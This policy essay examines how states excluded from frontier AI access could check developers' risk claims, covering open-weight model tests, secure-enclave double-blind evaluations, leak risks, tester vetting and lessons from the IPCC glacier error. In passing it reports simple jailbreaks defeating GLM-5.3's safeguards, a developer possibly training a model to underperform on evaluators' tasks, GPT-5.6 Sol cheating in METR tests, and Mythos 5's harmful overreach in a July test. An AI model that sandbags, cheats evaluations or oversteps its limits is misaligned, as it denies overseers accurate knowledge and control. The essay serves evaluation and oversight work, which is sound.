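In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could build sophisticated exploits, or cyberattack programs, from start to finish by itself. Most governments had to rely on Anthropic's account. Five months later, the Anthropic study *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download by then, was also good at building exploits.

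Several organisations outside the leading developers tested GLM-5.3. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on 30 October that found the model more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor (日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026)). The security firm Irregular gave the model 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). Epoch AI had it study security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. Lee reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that the model turned the fixes into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

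A finance ministry that had doubted the April announcement could therefore watch an AI model do this kind of work on computers the ministry controlled. That would show the ability is real, but it would not prove that Mythos Preview had it in April. GLM-5.3 may also be less capable than Mythos Preview. Counting Epoch AI's gap back from GLM-5.3's announcement in August gives January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

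A state could make such a check more convincing by preparing for it as soon as it hears the claim. Its testers would write down what the closed model can supposedly do and build perhaps 20 secret tasks that require that ability. They would try the tasks on the best open-weight model available, which should fail most of them. When a newer open-weight model appeared to have caught up, they would run the tasks on it. If it succeeded, the original claim would be more plausible, since closed models are usually ahead. The testers would learn little about the closed model from a failure, because the open one might be weaker.

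Testers can check a closed model's published score without waiting for an open model to catch up, if the same evaluator has given both kinds of model the same test. CAISI ran GLM-5.2, an open model, and Mythos Preview, a closed one, on ExploitBench, the public browser test later used on Kimi K3. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. An excluded state can repeat only the GLM-5.2 test. If its testers also got about 21%, they would have reason to believe that CAISI ran the test competently, and so to put more trust in its figure for Mythos Preview. A result of 40% would need explaining. They should expect small differences, since the joint British and American assessment later gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24%. This method can reveal an evaluator's mistakes, but it can't catch an evaluator who reports the open model's score honestly and invents the closed model's.

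The state can immediately check claims about the open-weight models themselves. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got round GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, so a third country might suspect it of exaggerating and could run its own test to find out. Testers have already reported different results for GLM-5.2. The nonprofit SaferAI found that the model refused none of its risky cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI found that the model refused most openly malicious cyber questions but none of the practical exploit-building tasks. The wording of the tasks may explain the difference.

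### Claims that a downloaded model cannot settle

Fasano and colleagues also report that the attacks that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Downloading GLM-5.3 doesn't help an outsider check the Claude result, because outsiders can test the safeguards around a closed service only as customers or with the developer's permission.

It is also hard to infer how one model will behave from how another does. A tracker described in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) found large differences in how leading models behave as agents, with open-weight models doing worst. If Kimi K3.1 Pro cheats in a test, that is only weak evidence about whether a Claude or GPT model would.

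Predictions of harm are even harder to check. In early October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the April warnings about Mythos had been exaggerated, because there was little public sign of serious damage more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights. A wave of critical software flaws then came to light. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument, but nervously, and conceded that "fine" might not be the right word for what was coming. The lack of early damage is also ambiguous evidence, because the warnings may have helped prevent the predicted harm. Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before GLM-5.3 appeared.

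A delayed check also comes too late to influence a release. A bank that waited until September to believe Anthropic would have lost five months of time to repair its software. The check is more useful for judging the next warning, because a government will know whether the same company or agency was right last time.

### The cost of public weights

The features that help testers also help attackers. AISI points out that once weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and anyone can remove the safeguards. Epoch AI's $1,000 attacks on Firefox would cost a criminal about the same. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, but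 states with few security engineers, including many excluded states, will be slower to do so.

This danger comes from the developer's decision to publish the model. A government that downloads the model to test it adds very little to the danger, because attackers already have the file. The government does not have to protect the weights from theft, as it would with a closed model, but it should guard any working exploits its tests produce. Easier testing is a weak reason to publish a model that can build cyberattacks, since a developer could give testers the same access privately.

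Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety work and let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments. If developers of open-weight models included foreign testing institutes among such partners, excluded states could examine a model before its release, when the developer could still decide to keep the weights private.

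## Security costs of giving more states access

Testing by a government adds almost no security risk once a developer has published a model's weights. With a closed model, the developer still has secrets to protect, and the evaluator may too. The risk from each additional evaluator depends on which of these secrets it holds and how it accesses the model.

### What could leak

The worst outcome would be theft of a model's weights, because nobody could undo it. A thief could run the model without its safeguards, and neither the developer nor its government could shut down the stolen copy.

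Trade secrets include the model's design, the make-up of its training data and the workings of its safety filters. Most of these are worth more to a rival company than to a criminal, though details of the filters would help anyone trying to get past them. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work with several developers could also unintentionally pass know-how between them.

A tester also learns what an unreleased model can do. If this information leaked, it could move share prices, and competitors could learn what is achievable or attackers what will soon be possible. But it usually stays secret only until the developer releases or announces the model.

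Test results can themselves be dangerous because they may include working cyberattacks, ways around a model's safeguards, or lists of flaws in other people's software. In June 2026, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US gov systems* reported that it was unclear whether anyone could immediately exploit the flaws the model had found. A leaked list of such flaws could do serious harm even if the model's weights stayed secure. The list would become less dangerous as engineers fixed the software, but a leaked recipe for a biological weapon would remain dangerous.

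### Four ways to reach a model

If a tester queries a model on the developer's servers, the weights stay there, and the developer can record what the tester does and close the account at any time. Some secrets may still leak. Charnock and colleagues explain that a tester who sees the probabilities behind each word can work out the model's size and parts of its design. Access to the internals makes it easier to reconstruct more, possibly even some of the weights. A malicious tester with a version of the model that never refuses requests could also use it to attack someone.

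In a secure room, testers work on the developer's machines under supervision and take no records with them. Other industries already screen and escort such visitors and ban their wireless devices. But *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) argues that routine scrutiny needs infrastructure that can grow with demand, and a room can't do that. If 20 states took turns using the same room for 20 working days each, testing a single model would take 400 working days, or more than a year and a half.

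Protected hardware can run a test while hiding the model from the evaluator and the test from the developer. The last option, a copy of the weights held abroad, gives the tester the most freedom and the developer the least protection. The European Commission may ask for weights, but Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator that has received an unencrypted copy of a frontier model so that it could keep its tests secret.

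The table gives a rough rating of each risk under each form of access.

| What could leak | Queries to the developer's servers | Visits to a secure room | Protected hardware | Copy held abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Low | Low | Low, if the hardware works as intended | High |
| Trade secrets | Low, but rises with the depth of access | Medium: visitors may see documents and meet staff | Low | High |
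| Unpublished capabilities | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Dangerous test results | Medium: both sides hold them | Low, if the records stay in the room | Low, if only scores come out | Medium: the tester holds them |
| The evaluator's secret tests | High: the developer can read them | Medium | Low | Low |

The form of access makes little difference to whether unpublished capabilities stay secret, because the tester learns the result in every case. The only protections are the testers' discretion and keeping their number small.

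### How both sides can keep their secrets

Query access protects the evaluator's tests least. A developer that can read the questions might train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds that a developer could train a model to underperform on those tasks, which would hide a dangerous ability from the evaluator.

Protected hardware prevents this with a secure enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts everything in its working memory so that even the company that owns the computer cannot read it. The chip also calculates a digital fingerprint of the software it is running and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Each side checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. If someone has changed the software, the fingerprints differ and neither side sends anything.

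One side's code could still copy the other's secrets and send them out. In the method Trask and colleagues describe, each side therefore reads the other's code before it runs. Either side may black out the parts of its code that contain trade secrets, but a program checks that these parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Once both sides approve the test, it runs, and the enclave sends the results to the agreed side and shuts down. According to Nvidia, the encryption slows the chips by less than 5%.

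Anthropic and AISI tried an early version in 2024 with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. Neither side risked a real secret. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how the old public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's models and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for AISI's tests. Each organisation first offered a fake version of its material, so that a researcher could write the test code without seeing the original. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call, including 71 seconds of computing. Most of the time went to people reading and approving code, which would take much longer for a complicated test.

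The next trial, which Google announced on 27 August 2026 in Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, used real secrets. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model that ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. AVERI used questions about weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime that the benchmark organisation MLCommons had kept in reserve and no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own secret questions, which tried to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers.

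Trask and colleagues report no scores from either test, so the trial is evidence that the method works in practice, but not of how safe the model is. They all work for organisations that took part, but they are candid about the gaps, which matter a good deal to a government that does not already trust Google.

The most serious problem is that some of Google's code relied on private components that the team could not replace in time, so nobody outside Google could inspect all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also could not rebuild every part of the enclave's software to check its fingerprint, and they relied on Google's services to verify the hardware. An enclave is normally secure unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude. Here the cloud company was also the developer under test, so the evaluators had one fewer independent party to rely on. A neutral cloud company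 would help, but an excluded state that distrusts Washington may still distrust the chips, which are also American.

Enclaves also fail for ordinary reasons. When the security firm Trail of Bits audited a similar system that WhatsApp uses for private AI features, it found 28 problems, eight of them serious. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a flaw in which the system loaded some settings after taking the fingerprint. A malicious employee of Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have used those settings to run hostile code while the fingerprint still looked correct. The audit led to repairs, which is a good reason to let outsiders attack any enclave before a developer puts valuable weights in it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) states that a system ready for real use must protect the questions before they enter, the weights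 in the chip's memory, the computation, and the answers until they reach the right person.

The largest models need many chips at once, and the team behind the 2024 trial warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal something about the model. The 2026 trial did not include a test like The Last Ones, in which a model attacks a simulated network over many steps. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could make such tests safer, because it would stop if the model altered its own software, but nobody has shown this yet.

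Hiding the test from the developer also creates a risk, because the developer can no longer see whether the tester is asking for help with a real attack. The enclave could release only a final score, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes, which would give a malicious tester little of use. But an honest tester would also lose the transcripts. METR examined what GPT-5.6 Sol did and discovered how often it cheated, which a score alone would have hidden. A compromise would be to release the scores at once and let a few cleared staff from both sides read selected transcripts in a secure room.

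### Five holders and twenty

Suppose each holder of a secret has a 2% chance of leaking it in any one year, independently of the others. Each then has a 0.98 chance of keeping it, so the chance of at least one leak among *n* holders is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is about 10% for five holders and 33% for 20. Over five years, the chance for 20 holders rises to 87%. The 2% is invented, but the risk grows with the number of holders whatever the figure.

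The 33% figure greatly overstates the risk that query access poses to the weights, because a tester who sends queries does not hold them. The developer does, and it would have its own 2% yearly risk even if no foreign government tested the model. If each tester's account added a 0.05% chance that someone would use it to reach the weights, twenty testers would raise the yearly risk from 2% to about 3%. The 33% would apply only if the developer sent each tester a copy of the weights.

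The calculation fits test results better, since each tester may keep a copy. It also fits access to the model itself, which a thief can gain by taking over an account. But many organisations already have such access. By June 2026 Anthropic had extended Project Glasswing to more than 150 of them. If each had a 2% chance per year of losing control of its access, 150 organisations would have an average of three such losses a year, and adding 20 governments would raise that to 3.4. This slightly understates the risk the governments would add, because evaluators need versions with the safeguards off, and a thief could do more with those.

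States could reduce the number of teams with access to a model by sharing a testing team. If 20 governments relied on one regional institute or UN secretariat, only one team would have access, although all 20 governments might receive its findings.

Real holders would also differ in their risk of a leak. If 19 laboratories each have a 1% chance of a leak and a twentieth, which is badly run, has a 20% chance, the chance of at least one leak is 34%. Without the twentieth, it falls to 17%.

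### What recent breaches suggest

Several of the publicly known security failures of 2026 began with contractors and suppliers. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* describes how a small group of outsiders got into Mythos Preview through a contractor's systems on the day Anthropic announced it. Fortune (2026) reports that one member of the group worked for a contractor, and that the group guessed the model's location using information stolen earlier from another company. They could use the model, but there is no sign that they obtained its weights. In October, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) described how outside AI agents had entered the company's business systems through third-party software. Anthropic said that this intrusion did not reach the weights.

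AISI's July incident was a different kind of failure. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes the model's behavior as severe overreach. No secret leaked, but the test caused trouble outside the laboratory. Cutting the test off from the internet would have prevented that, but better protection for the weights would not have.

These incidents are weak evidence about which holders are safest. Very few foreign governments have tested restricted models, so they have had few chances to fail, and a spy who copied a file would probably go unreported. Still, the incidents suggest that a developer worried about leaks should scrutinize its suppliers at least as closely as a foreign institute that only sends queries.

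### Who counts as reliable

The badly run laboratory in the example contributes about as much risk as the other 19 together, which is the leading powers' best argument for choosing testers by reliability. Some governments also attack other countries' computer networks, and an unrestricted model would help them do it. Washington can add that a leak is permanent, while a state that waits for a model's release loses only time. However, the state's banks may have needed that time to repair their software.

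Excluded states can reply that the leading powers apply this test to others and not to themselves. The American export order of June 2026 restricted access by nationality without assessing reliability (Fortune, 2026). It barred a British tester with a security clearance but not a careless American contractor. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, the government did not give Anthropic specific details of its security concern.

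The rules for American organisations are not much clearer. An executive order allows the government to examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no public criteria define a trusted partner. The director of the National Security Agency helps set the threshold for examination and decides which models meet it, and no outside expert checks for mistakes. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had finalised its voluntary testing framework in August without publishing it. A foreign institute that wanted to become a trusted partner would therefore not know what to improve.

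The US government also has an intelligence interest in the test results. A model that finds flaws in American software will also find them in Indian or Brazilian software, and the agency that tests the model first could keep some of those flaws secret for US intelligence services to use. Other states cannot check whether it does this.

If American contractors are careless, governments have good reason to publish one set of security criteria and apply it to every tester. That carelessness does not make any particular excluded state a safe partner, or justify adding a careless foreign laboratory. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST, the American standards agency, to publish such criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. Its proposal concerns companies that run critical infrastructure, but a government could use much the same list for foreign testers: an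 outside security audit, screened staff, separate computers for tests, and a duty to report incidents quickly. A laboratory that failed would know why, and American laboratories could fail on the same grounds as foreign ones.

### Vetting, stages, delay and liability

Access can grow as a tester proves itself. Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access as queries with minimal information about the model, partial access to internals with substantial information, and full access with comprehensive information. They suggest the first for minor updates and the third for models far more capable than earlier ones. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes four levels in AVERI's audit scheme. The first takes a few weeks and uses limited non-public information, while the fourth continues for years with access to everything.

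Both schemes match the depth of access to the audit or the model. A scheme for new testing states would also have to consider the tester's record. An institute might begin by querying a model already on sale, with the safeguards off. After a year without a serious incident, it could test unreleased models in the same way, and after another year it could examine model internals on protected hardware. It would never need a copy of the weights. A developer or the US government could keep a state at the first stage indefinitely, so the agreement should list the conditions for each stage and require a written decision, with reasons, within a few months of an application.

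Charnock and colleagues recommend controls on individual testers that are common in other industries. Accounts would expire automatically, each person would see only what the job requires, and no one person would control a whole task. Who should screen the staff is harder to settle. A small state may have no agency that developers trust, and it may not want American intelligence officers investigating its civil servants. A regional institute could have its own screening office, which developers could inspect without receiving the personal files. All these controls also take up the developer's staff time, which is another reason for states to apply jointly.

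Testers can delay publishing dangerous content. A tester could publish its scores when the model is released, but withhold the technical details of any software flaws until 90 days after telling the software's makers, a common deadline in the industry. The date should be fixed, because an open-ended delay could be used to block publication altogether.

Liability is harder to use, because an institute with a budget of $10 million a year could not pay for stolen weights that cost billions to develop, and a company would find it difficult to sue a foreign government. The agreement could instead require each institute to deposit a sum, say $500,000. The institute would lose both the deposit and its access after a careless leak. A developer that trained a model on an institute's secret questions should likewise pay for the institute to write new ones.

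## Whether independent evaluation leads states to accept risk findings

Giving more states access to frontier models costs money and adds some security risk, but supporters expect governments to be more willing to act on a warning if they can check it or trust whoever checked it. Whether the supporters are right depends on why governments reject warnings.

### Distrust, cost and rival findings

One reason states may reject risk findings is that they distrust the source. A government that cannot check a warning about a dangerous model has to consider the motives of the country issuing it, which may benefit from the warning. The United States, for example, could use such a warning to justify export restrictions that also protect American companies' lead. If distrust is the main obstacle, independent evaluation should help a great deal.

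Another possible explanation is that governments accept findings that require little of them and look for faults in findings that would be hard to act on. If so, better evidence would only change what they dispute. After the Khan Shaykhun attack, for instance, Russia mostly disputed its Syrian ally's responsibility, not the laboratories' finding of sarin.

On a more pessimistic view, wider evaluation could make agreement harder. More evaluators will produce more conflicting results, and each side can cite the ones that suit it, as China did with the test-ban organisation's first statement on Lop Nur.

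Distrust cannot fully explain how states respond to risk findings, because finance ministers and India's cybersecurity agency acted on the warnings about Mythos Preview without being able to test it. But the warnings only gave them a reason to repair their own software, which was worth doing anyway. They might have been more sceptical if someone had used the same warnings to justify taking a model away from them.

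### What makes governments use a scientific assessment

Environmental researchers have studied a similar problem. *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* (Clark, Mitchell and Cash, 2006) introduces a project on why some international assessments of problems such as climate change and acid rain influenced policy while others had little effect. It defines an assessment as a formal effort to assemble knowledge and publish it in a form useful for decisions. AISI's published evaluation of Mythos Preview would count, but a private briefing from Anthropic to a ministry would not.

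The researchers first expected the content of the reports, and the links between their writers and users, to explain most of the difference. After a first round of case studies, they concluded that the process mattered more than the report. Officials and scientists who had argued over the data together were changing their views before publication.

They also concluded that credibility, or confidence that the data and reasoning are sound, was only one of three judgements that mattered. Users had to find an assessment salient, meaning relevant to a decision they faced, and legitimate, meaning that the process was fair and considered the concerns of those affected. A ministry in Nairobi might find a British test of a model's hacking skills credible. But it might not find the test salient if its main worry is fraud in Kiswahili, or legitimate if nobody asked Kenya what to test.

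Different audiences can judge the same assessment differently. Clark and colleagues found that an assessment apparently needed a minimum level of salience, credibility and legitimacy to have influence, though reaching that minimum did not guarantee influence. Improving one can damage another. For example, a team made up only of the most experienced testers might impress specialists but exclude the people a sceptical government trusts. Clark, Mitchell and colleagues argue in *Information as Influence* that institutions can manage such tensions through their rules on who participates, how they frame the problem and what they cover. Cash, Clark and colleagues explore the same trade-offs in American water management, agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*.

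The nine case studies in the 2006 book give mixed support to the idea that participation leads to acceptance. In its favour, Liliana Andonova found that Polish and Bulgarian actors responded differently to assessments commissioned by the European Union and the World Bank because the assessment processes differed, from collecting the data to writing the final reports. Frank Biermann studied why global assessments of climate change and biodiversity had much less influence in India than in developed countries. In a related 2001 article, he reported that India's government showed little interest in involving more of its experts in the IPCC's climate assessments.

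Noelle Eckley Selin describes a contrary case, in which air pollution assessments focused on Europe and North America significantly influenced worldwide negotiations over persistent organic pollutants, a group of long-lasting toxic chemicals. An assessment can evidently shape a global agreement even if it was not designed for most of the countries involved.

Politics sometimes mattered more than the assessors' work. Stacy VanDeveer attributes the growing influence of acid rain assessments in Central and Eastern Europe largely to political change in the region, and Wendy Torrance gives politics much of the credit for the success of a 1985 climate assessment after earlier ones had failed. Aarti Gupta found that countries negotiating over the safety of genetically modified organisms could not agree on how to share information until they had settled whether there was a problem and what kind.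 AI negotiators could have the same difficulty, since governments do not agree on which model abilities are dangerous enough to need rules.

The other three cases concern local decisions by coastal planners in Maine and Hawai'i, by farmers in Zimbabwe who received rainfall forecasts, and by US farmers who draw water from the High Plains aquifer. They are less relevant to governments, and the aquifer study does not involve a global assessment.

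Clark and colleagues chose the cases to develop ideas rather than test them, so the book cannot show how much participation raises the chance of acceptance. The reasoning may also be circular. If a researcher judges an assessment legitimate partly because governments used it, its legitimacy cannot then explain why they used it.

Other research supports the cost explanation. Rietig (2014) found that participants in the United Nations climate talks interpreted the same agreed IPCC findings differently depending on their political objectives.

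Researchers can rarely separate the effects of distrust and cost using case histories, but they could with an experiment. They could show officials the same finding about an AI model while randomly varying whether testers from the officials' own country took part and whether acting on the finding would be cheap or expensive. They would then ask each official whether they believed the finding and, separately, whether the government should act on it. If participation raised the share who believed the finding from 50% to 60%, the researchers would need about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few states have that many officials working on AI. Surveying the public would be easier, but voters' trust in a finding may not predict whether ministers would trust it.

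### India and the melting glaciers

In 2007 the IPCC reported that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. Millions of people in northern India depend on water from those glaciers. The date had no sound basis. *The predictive state* (Mahony, 2014) traces it to a glaciologist's remark in a magazine interview in the late 1990s, which reached the IPCC through publications that had not been peer reviewed. The Hindu identifies him as the Indian scientist Syed Iqbal Hasnain.

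India had a chance to catch the mistake. The Hindu's account draws on a later investigation by the InterAcademy Council, an association of science academies. Six experts reviewed the first draft of the section, and none criticised it. Governments could also comment on the second draft. A reviewer in Israel pointed out that, according to the text, the glaciers would vanish by 2035 but still cover 100,000 square kilometres that year. A British reviewer cited evidence that some western Himalayan glaciers were growing. The authors did not change the text in response to either comment.

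The Indian government objected to a milder version of the claim in the draft summary for policymakers. It asked the authors to add a supporting reference or delete the claim, and they deleted it. But neither the government nor any Indian expert commented on the stronger version in the full chapter. The Hindu infers that the government's reviewers had read only the 20-page summary. A state with the right to review an AI evaluation would similarly need staff with time to read the test records as well as the conclusions.

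By 2009 the environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, had heard Indian glaciologists' doubts, and he commissioned V. K. Raina, a retired official of the Geological Survey of India, to review Indian research. Raina found that some glaciers were retreating and others advancing, and that no trend could be attributed to human-caused climate change. The IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed the review as "voodoo science".

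In a statement on the glaciers on 20 January 2010, the IPCC (2010) acknowledged the error about the date and repeated its broader conclusion that climate change would put more stress on water supplies. According to the United Nations, the IPCC and the UN secretary-general commissioned the InterAcademy Council's investigation in March.

Raina was right to doubt the date, but the IPCC's mistake did not prove the review's wider conclusion about climate change. The government seems to have recognised this. In a parliamentary answer that February (Lok Sabha, *IPCC Report on Himalayan Glaciers*, 2010), Ramesh said the 2035 claim rested on poorly substantiated estimates. He also said India needed long-term studies to establish why its glaciers were receding, including the effect of global warming.

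The case also gives some evidence on whether a messenger's nationality matters. Pachauri was Indian, and so was the scientist whose remark started the trouble. Yet when Mahony interviewed 27 scientists, journalists, politicians and campaigners in 2012, many described the IPCC as a Western body with little relevance to India. One researcher recalled that an Indian reviewer wrote on a funding proposal that "nobody reads the IPCC reports". The interviews cannot show what Indians in general thought, but they suggest that appointing a chair from a country is not enough to make its officials regard an institution as theirs.

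### A national network with a British model

Ramesh launched the Indian Network for Climate Change Assessment (INCCA) on 14 October 2009, three months before the IPCC's statement, though people often connect its creation with the glacier error. The network also built on an existing group that had prepared India's first report under the UN climate convention.

The controversy did change how the government justified the network. Mahony quotes a 2009 ministry document in which the IPCC's alarming findings are the reason for national assessments. In the foreword to INCCA's *Climate Change and India* (2010), Ramesh wrote that India should not depend on external studies about its glaciers, monsoons or even the rise in sea level. He added that the "scientific consensus" on many of these subjects was debatable.

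India continued to work with the IPCC. In February 2010, Prime Minister Manmohan Singh expressed "full confidence" in the IPCC process and announced that INCCA would contribute its findings to the next global report (Padma, 2010). Ramesh was less enthusiastic, saying that a country like India "cannot depend only on IPCC" (Governance Now, *Pachauri a climate evangelist, says Jairam*). The American climate envoy, Todd Stern, welcomed the Indian initiative and pointed out that US agencies did plenty of their own climate science (Governance Now, *US climate envoy supports India's decision for its own panel*, 2010).

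The network had more than 220 scientists at over 120 institutions, and 43 of them, from about 18 institutions, worked on the 2010 assessment. They projected that average temperatures in India would be 1.7 to 2.0°C higher in the 2030s than in the 1970s. Ramesh chose the 2030s, closer than the usual dates, partly so that the scientists would still be alive to answer for their predictions. But the assessment used a regional climate model from Britain's Hadley Centre and an emissions scenario from the IPCC, and its sea-level projections matched the IPCC's.

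India had therefore gained control over the assessment's design but still relied on foreign tools. If the British model had a systematic error, the Indian projections would contain it too. The assessment probably did more for legitimacy than for credibility, because Indian officials now heard much the same warning from scientists they had chosen and about regions and dates they cared about.

India had produced new evidence of its own in an earlier dispute, after American estimates of methane from its rice fields added to the pressure on it over emissions. *Methane Budget from Paddy Fields in India* (Parashar, 1994) describes a national measurement campaign that began in 1991 because earlier Indian figures of around three million tonnes a year rested on limited data. According to Zee News' *When Indian scientist disproved US data on methane emission*, Ramesh later credited the Indian scientist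 A. P. Mitra with showing that emissions averaged four million tonnes, a figure that American and international bodies then adopted. Ramesh was not a neutral source, and the result suited India. But if this account is right, India's rival finding settled the dispute by improving the evidence.

### How much a second evaluator should change a government's mind

An invented example shows why it matters whether an evaluator has independent evidence. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI model has a dangerous ability. Another power then announces that the model has it. The government believes that this power would make the announcement 90% of the time if the model had the ability, but also 60% of the time if it did not, because the power wants restrictions either way.

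Among 1,000 models like this one, the danger would be real for 100, and the power would announce it for 90 of those. It would also announce a danger for 540 of the 900 harmless models. Only 90 of the 630 announcements would be true, so the government should raise its estimate of the chance that the danger is real from 10% to 14%. The government learns very little from the announcement because it expected to hear one in most cases, whether or not the danger was real.

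Now a separate evaluator tests the 630 models. It reports a danger 80% of the time when there is one and 10% of the time when there is not, so it confirms 72 of the 90 true announcements and 54 of the 540 false ones. Of these 126 confirmed dangers, 72 are real, so the government's estimate should rise to 57%. The evaluator is less likely than the interested power to report a real danger, but its report is much stronger evidence because the evaluator raises far fewer false alarms.

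An evaluator that simply repeated the power's announcement would confirm all 630, and the estimate would stay at 14%.

The rise to 57% assumes that the evaluator is no more likely to raise a false alarm about a harmless model when the power has already raised one, and no more likely to confirm a real danger when the power has already announced it. Honest testers can break this assumption by using the same faulty scoring software or testing the same misconfigured version of a model. Suppose the evaluator repeats the announcement half the time and runs its own test the other half, and the government cannot tell which it has done. The evaluator would then confirm 81 true announcements and 297 false ones, and the estimate would rise only to 21%.

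| What the government hears after the power's announcement | Its estimate of the danger |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 14% |
| A separate evaluator confirms the danger | 57% |
| An evaluator repeats the announcement | 14% |
| An evaluator that repeats announcements half the time confirms the danger | 21% |
| A separate evaluator finds no danger | 4% |
| Two equally good, separate evaluators disagree | 23% |

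The bottom row shows that the worry about rival findings is partly justified. A government that counts both results should put the chance at 23%. But one that wants to dismiss the warning can cite only the negative result and talk as if the chance were 4%, and one that wants restrictions can cite only the positive result and talk as if it were 57%. Selective quotation would be harder if evaluators announced their tests in advance and published all the results in one place.

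The percentages assigned to each evaluator are also the government's own beliefs, and another government may hold different ones. If it suspected the evaluator of being too close to the interested power, it might assume a false-alarm rate of 60% instead of 10%. The same confirmation would then raise its estimate only from 14% to 18%. Taking part in the test could change that assumption, because the government's own staff would have seen how the evaluator worked. Participation should therefore increase trust, as long as the staff know enough to recognise a biased test. A national team that repeats a foreign test on its own computers is also useful because, even if it uses the same tasks, it can find that the result does not hold, unlike an evaluator that only passes on the announcement.

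### Believing a finding and accepting a restriction

A government that believes a danger is real may still refuse a restriction meant to reduce it. Suppose the danger in the example would cost the country $1 billion if it were real, and keeping the model out of banks and ministries would prevent half of that loss. The restriction is worth about $71 million to the government if it estimates a 14% chance that the danger is real, and about $286 million if it estimates a 57% chance.

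The separate evaluator therefore changes the decision only if the restriction's cost falls between those two figures. If it costs $50 million, the government should accept it on the interested power's word. If it costs $400 million, the government should refuse even after the evaluator confirms the danger, because it would need to be at least 80% sure before agreeing. Other countries could persuade it more easily with money. If they paid $150 million towards the cost, the government's share would fall to $250 million, and an estimate of 57% would be enough.

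This calculation leaves out fairness, which mattered a great deal in India's climate policy. Ramesh accepted the danger, calling India the country most vulnerable to climate change. But India refused binding emissions cuts for years because rich countries had caused most of the problem and emitted far more per person, and more precise climate measurements could not have answered that objection. In 1991 the Centre for Science and Environment, a campaign group in New Delhi, had distinguished "survival" emissions, such as those from a cooking stove in a poor village, from the "luxury" emissions of a large American car.

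A state might object in the same way if it had to give up an AI model that American companies could keep using. India has raised similar objections to the test-ban treaty and to the idea of AI rules set by Washington and Beijing.

India later became more flexible on climate. In 2007 Singh promised that its emissions per person would never exceed those of industrialised countries. By 2010 Indian and American negotiators were promoting a system in which each country would choose its own cuts and international bodies would monitor them. Ramesh told critics in parliament that India had no need to be defensive about foreign monitoring, since its scientists had shown they could correct mistaken claims from abroad.

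INCCA cannot have started this change, because Singh's promise came two years before the network existed. Some commentators thought India mainly feared being isolated. Still, Ramesh's argument suggests that national expertise can help in a modest way. A government with its own scientists can agree to outside checks more safely, because it can challenge a wrong result. It may also find an obligation easier to accept if it has chosen the terms itself. In AI, that could mean promising to test certain models before public bodies use them, and letting others inspect the results.

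Governments can also accept a restriction without believing the finding behind it. Anthropic obeyed the June export ban without knowing the details of the security concern that prompted it. A state that depends on American cloud services or loans might give in to similar pressure without trusting the evidence, and it would then have little reason to keep the restriction once the pressure ended.
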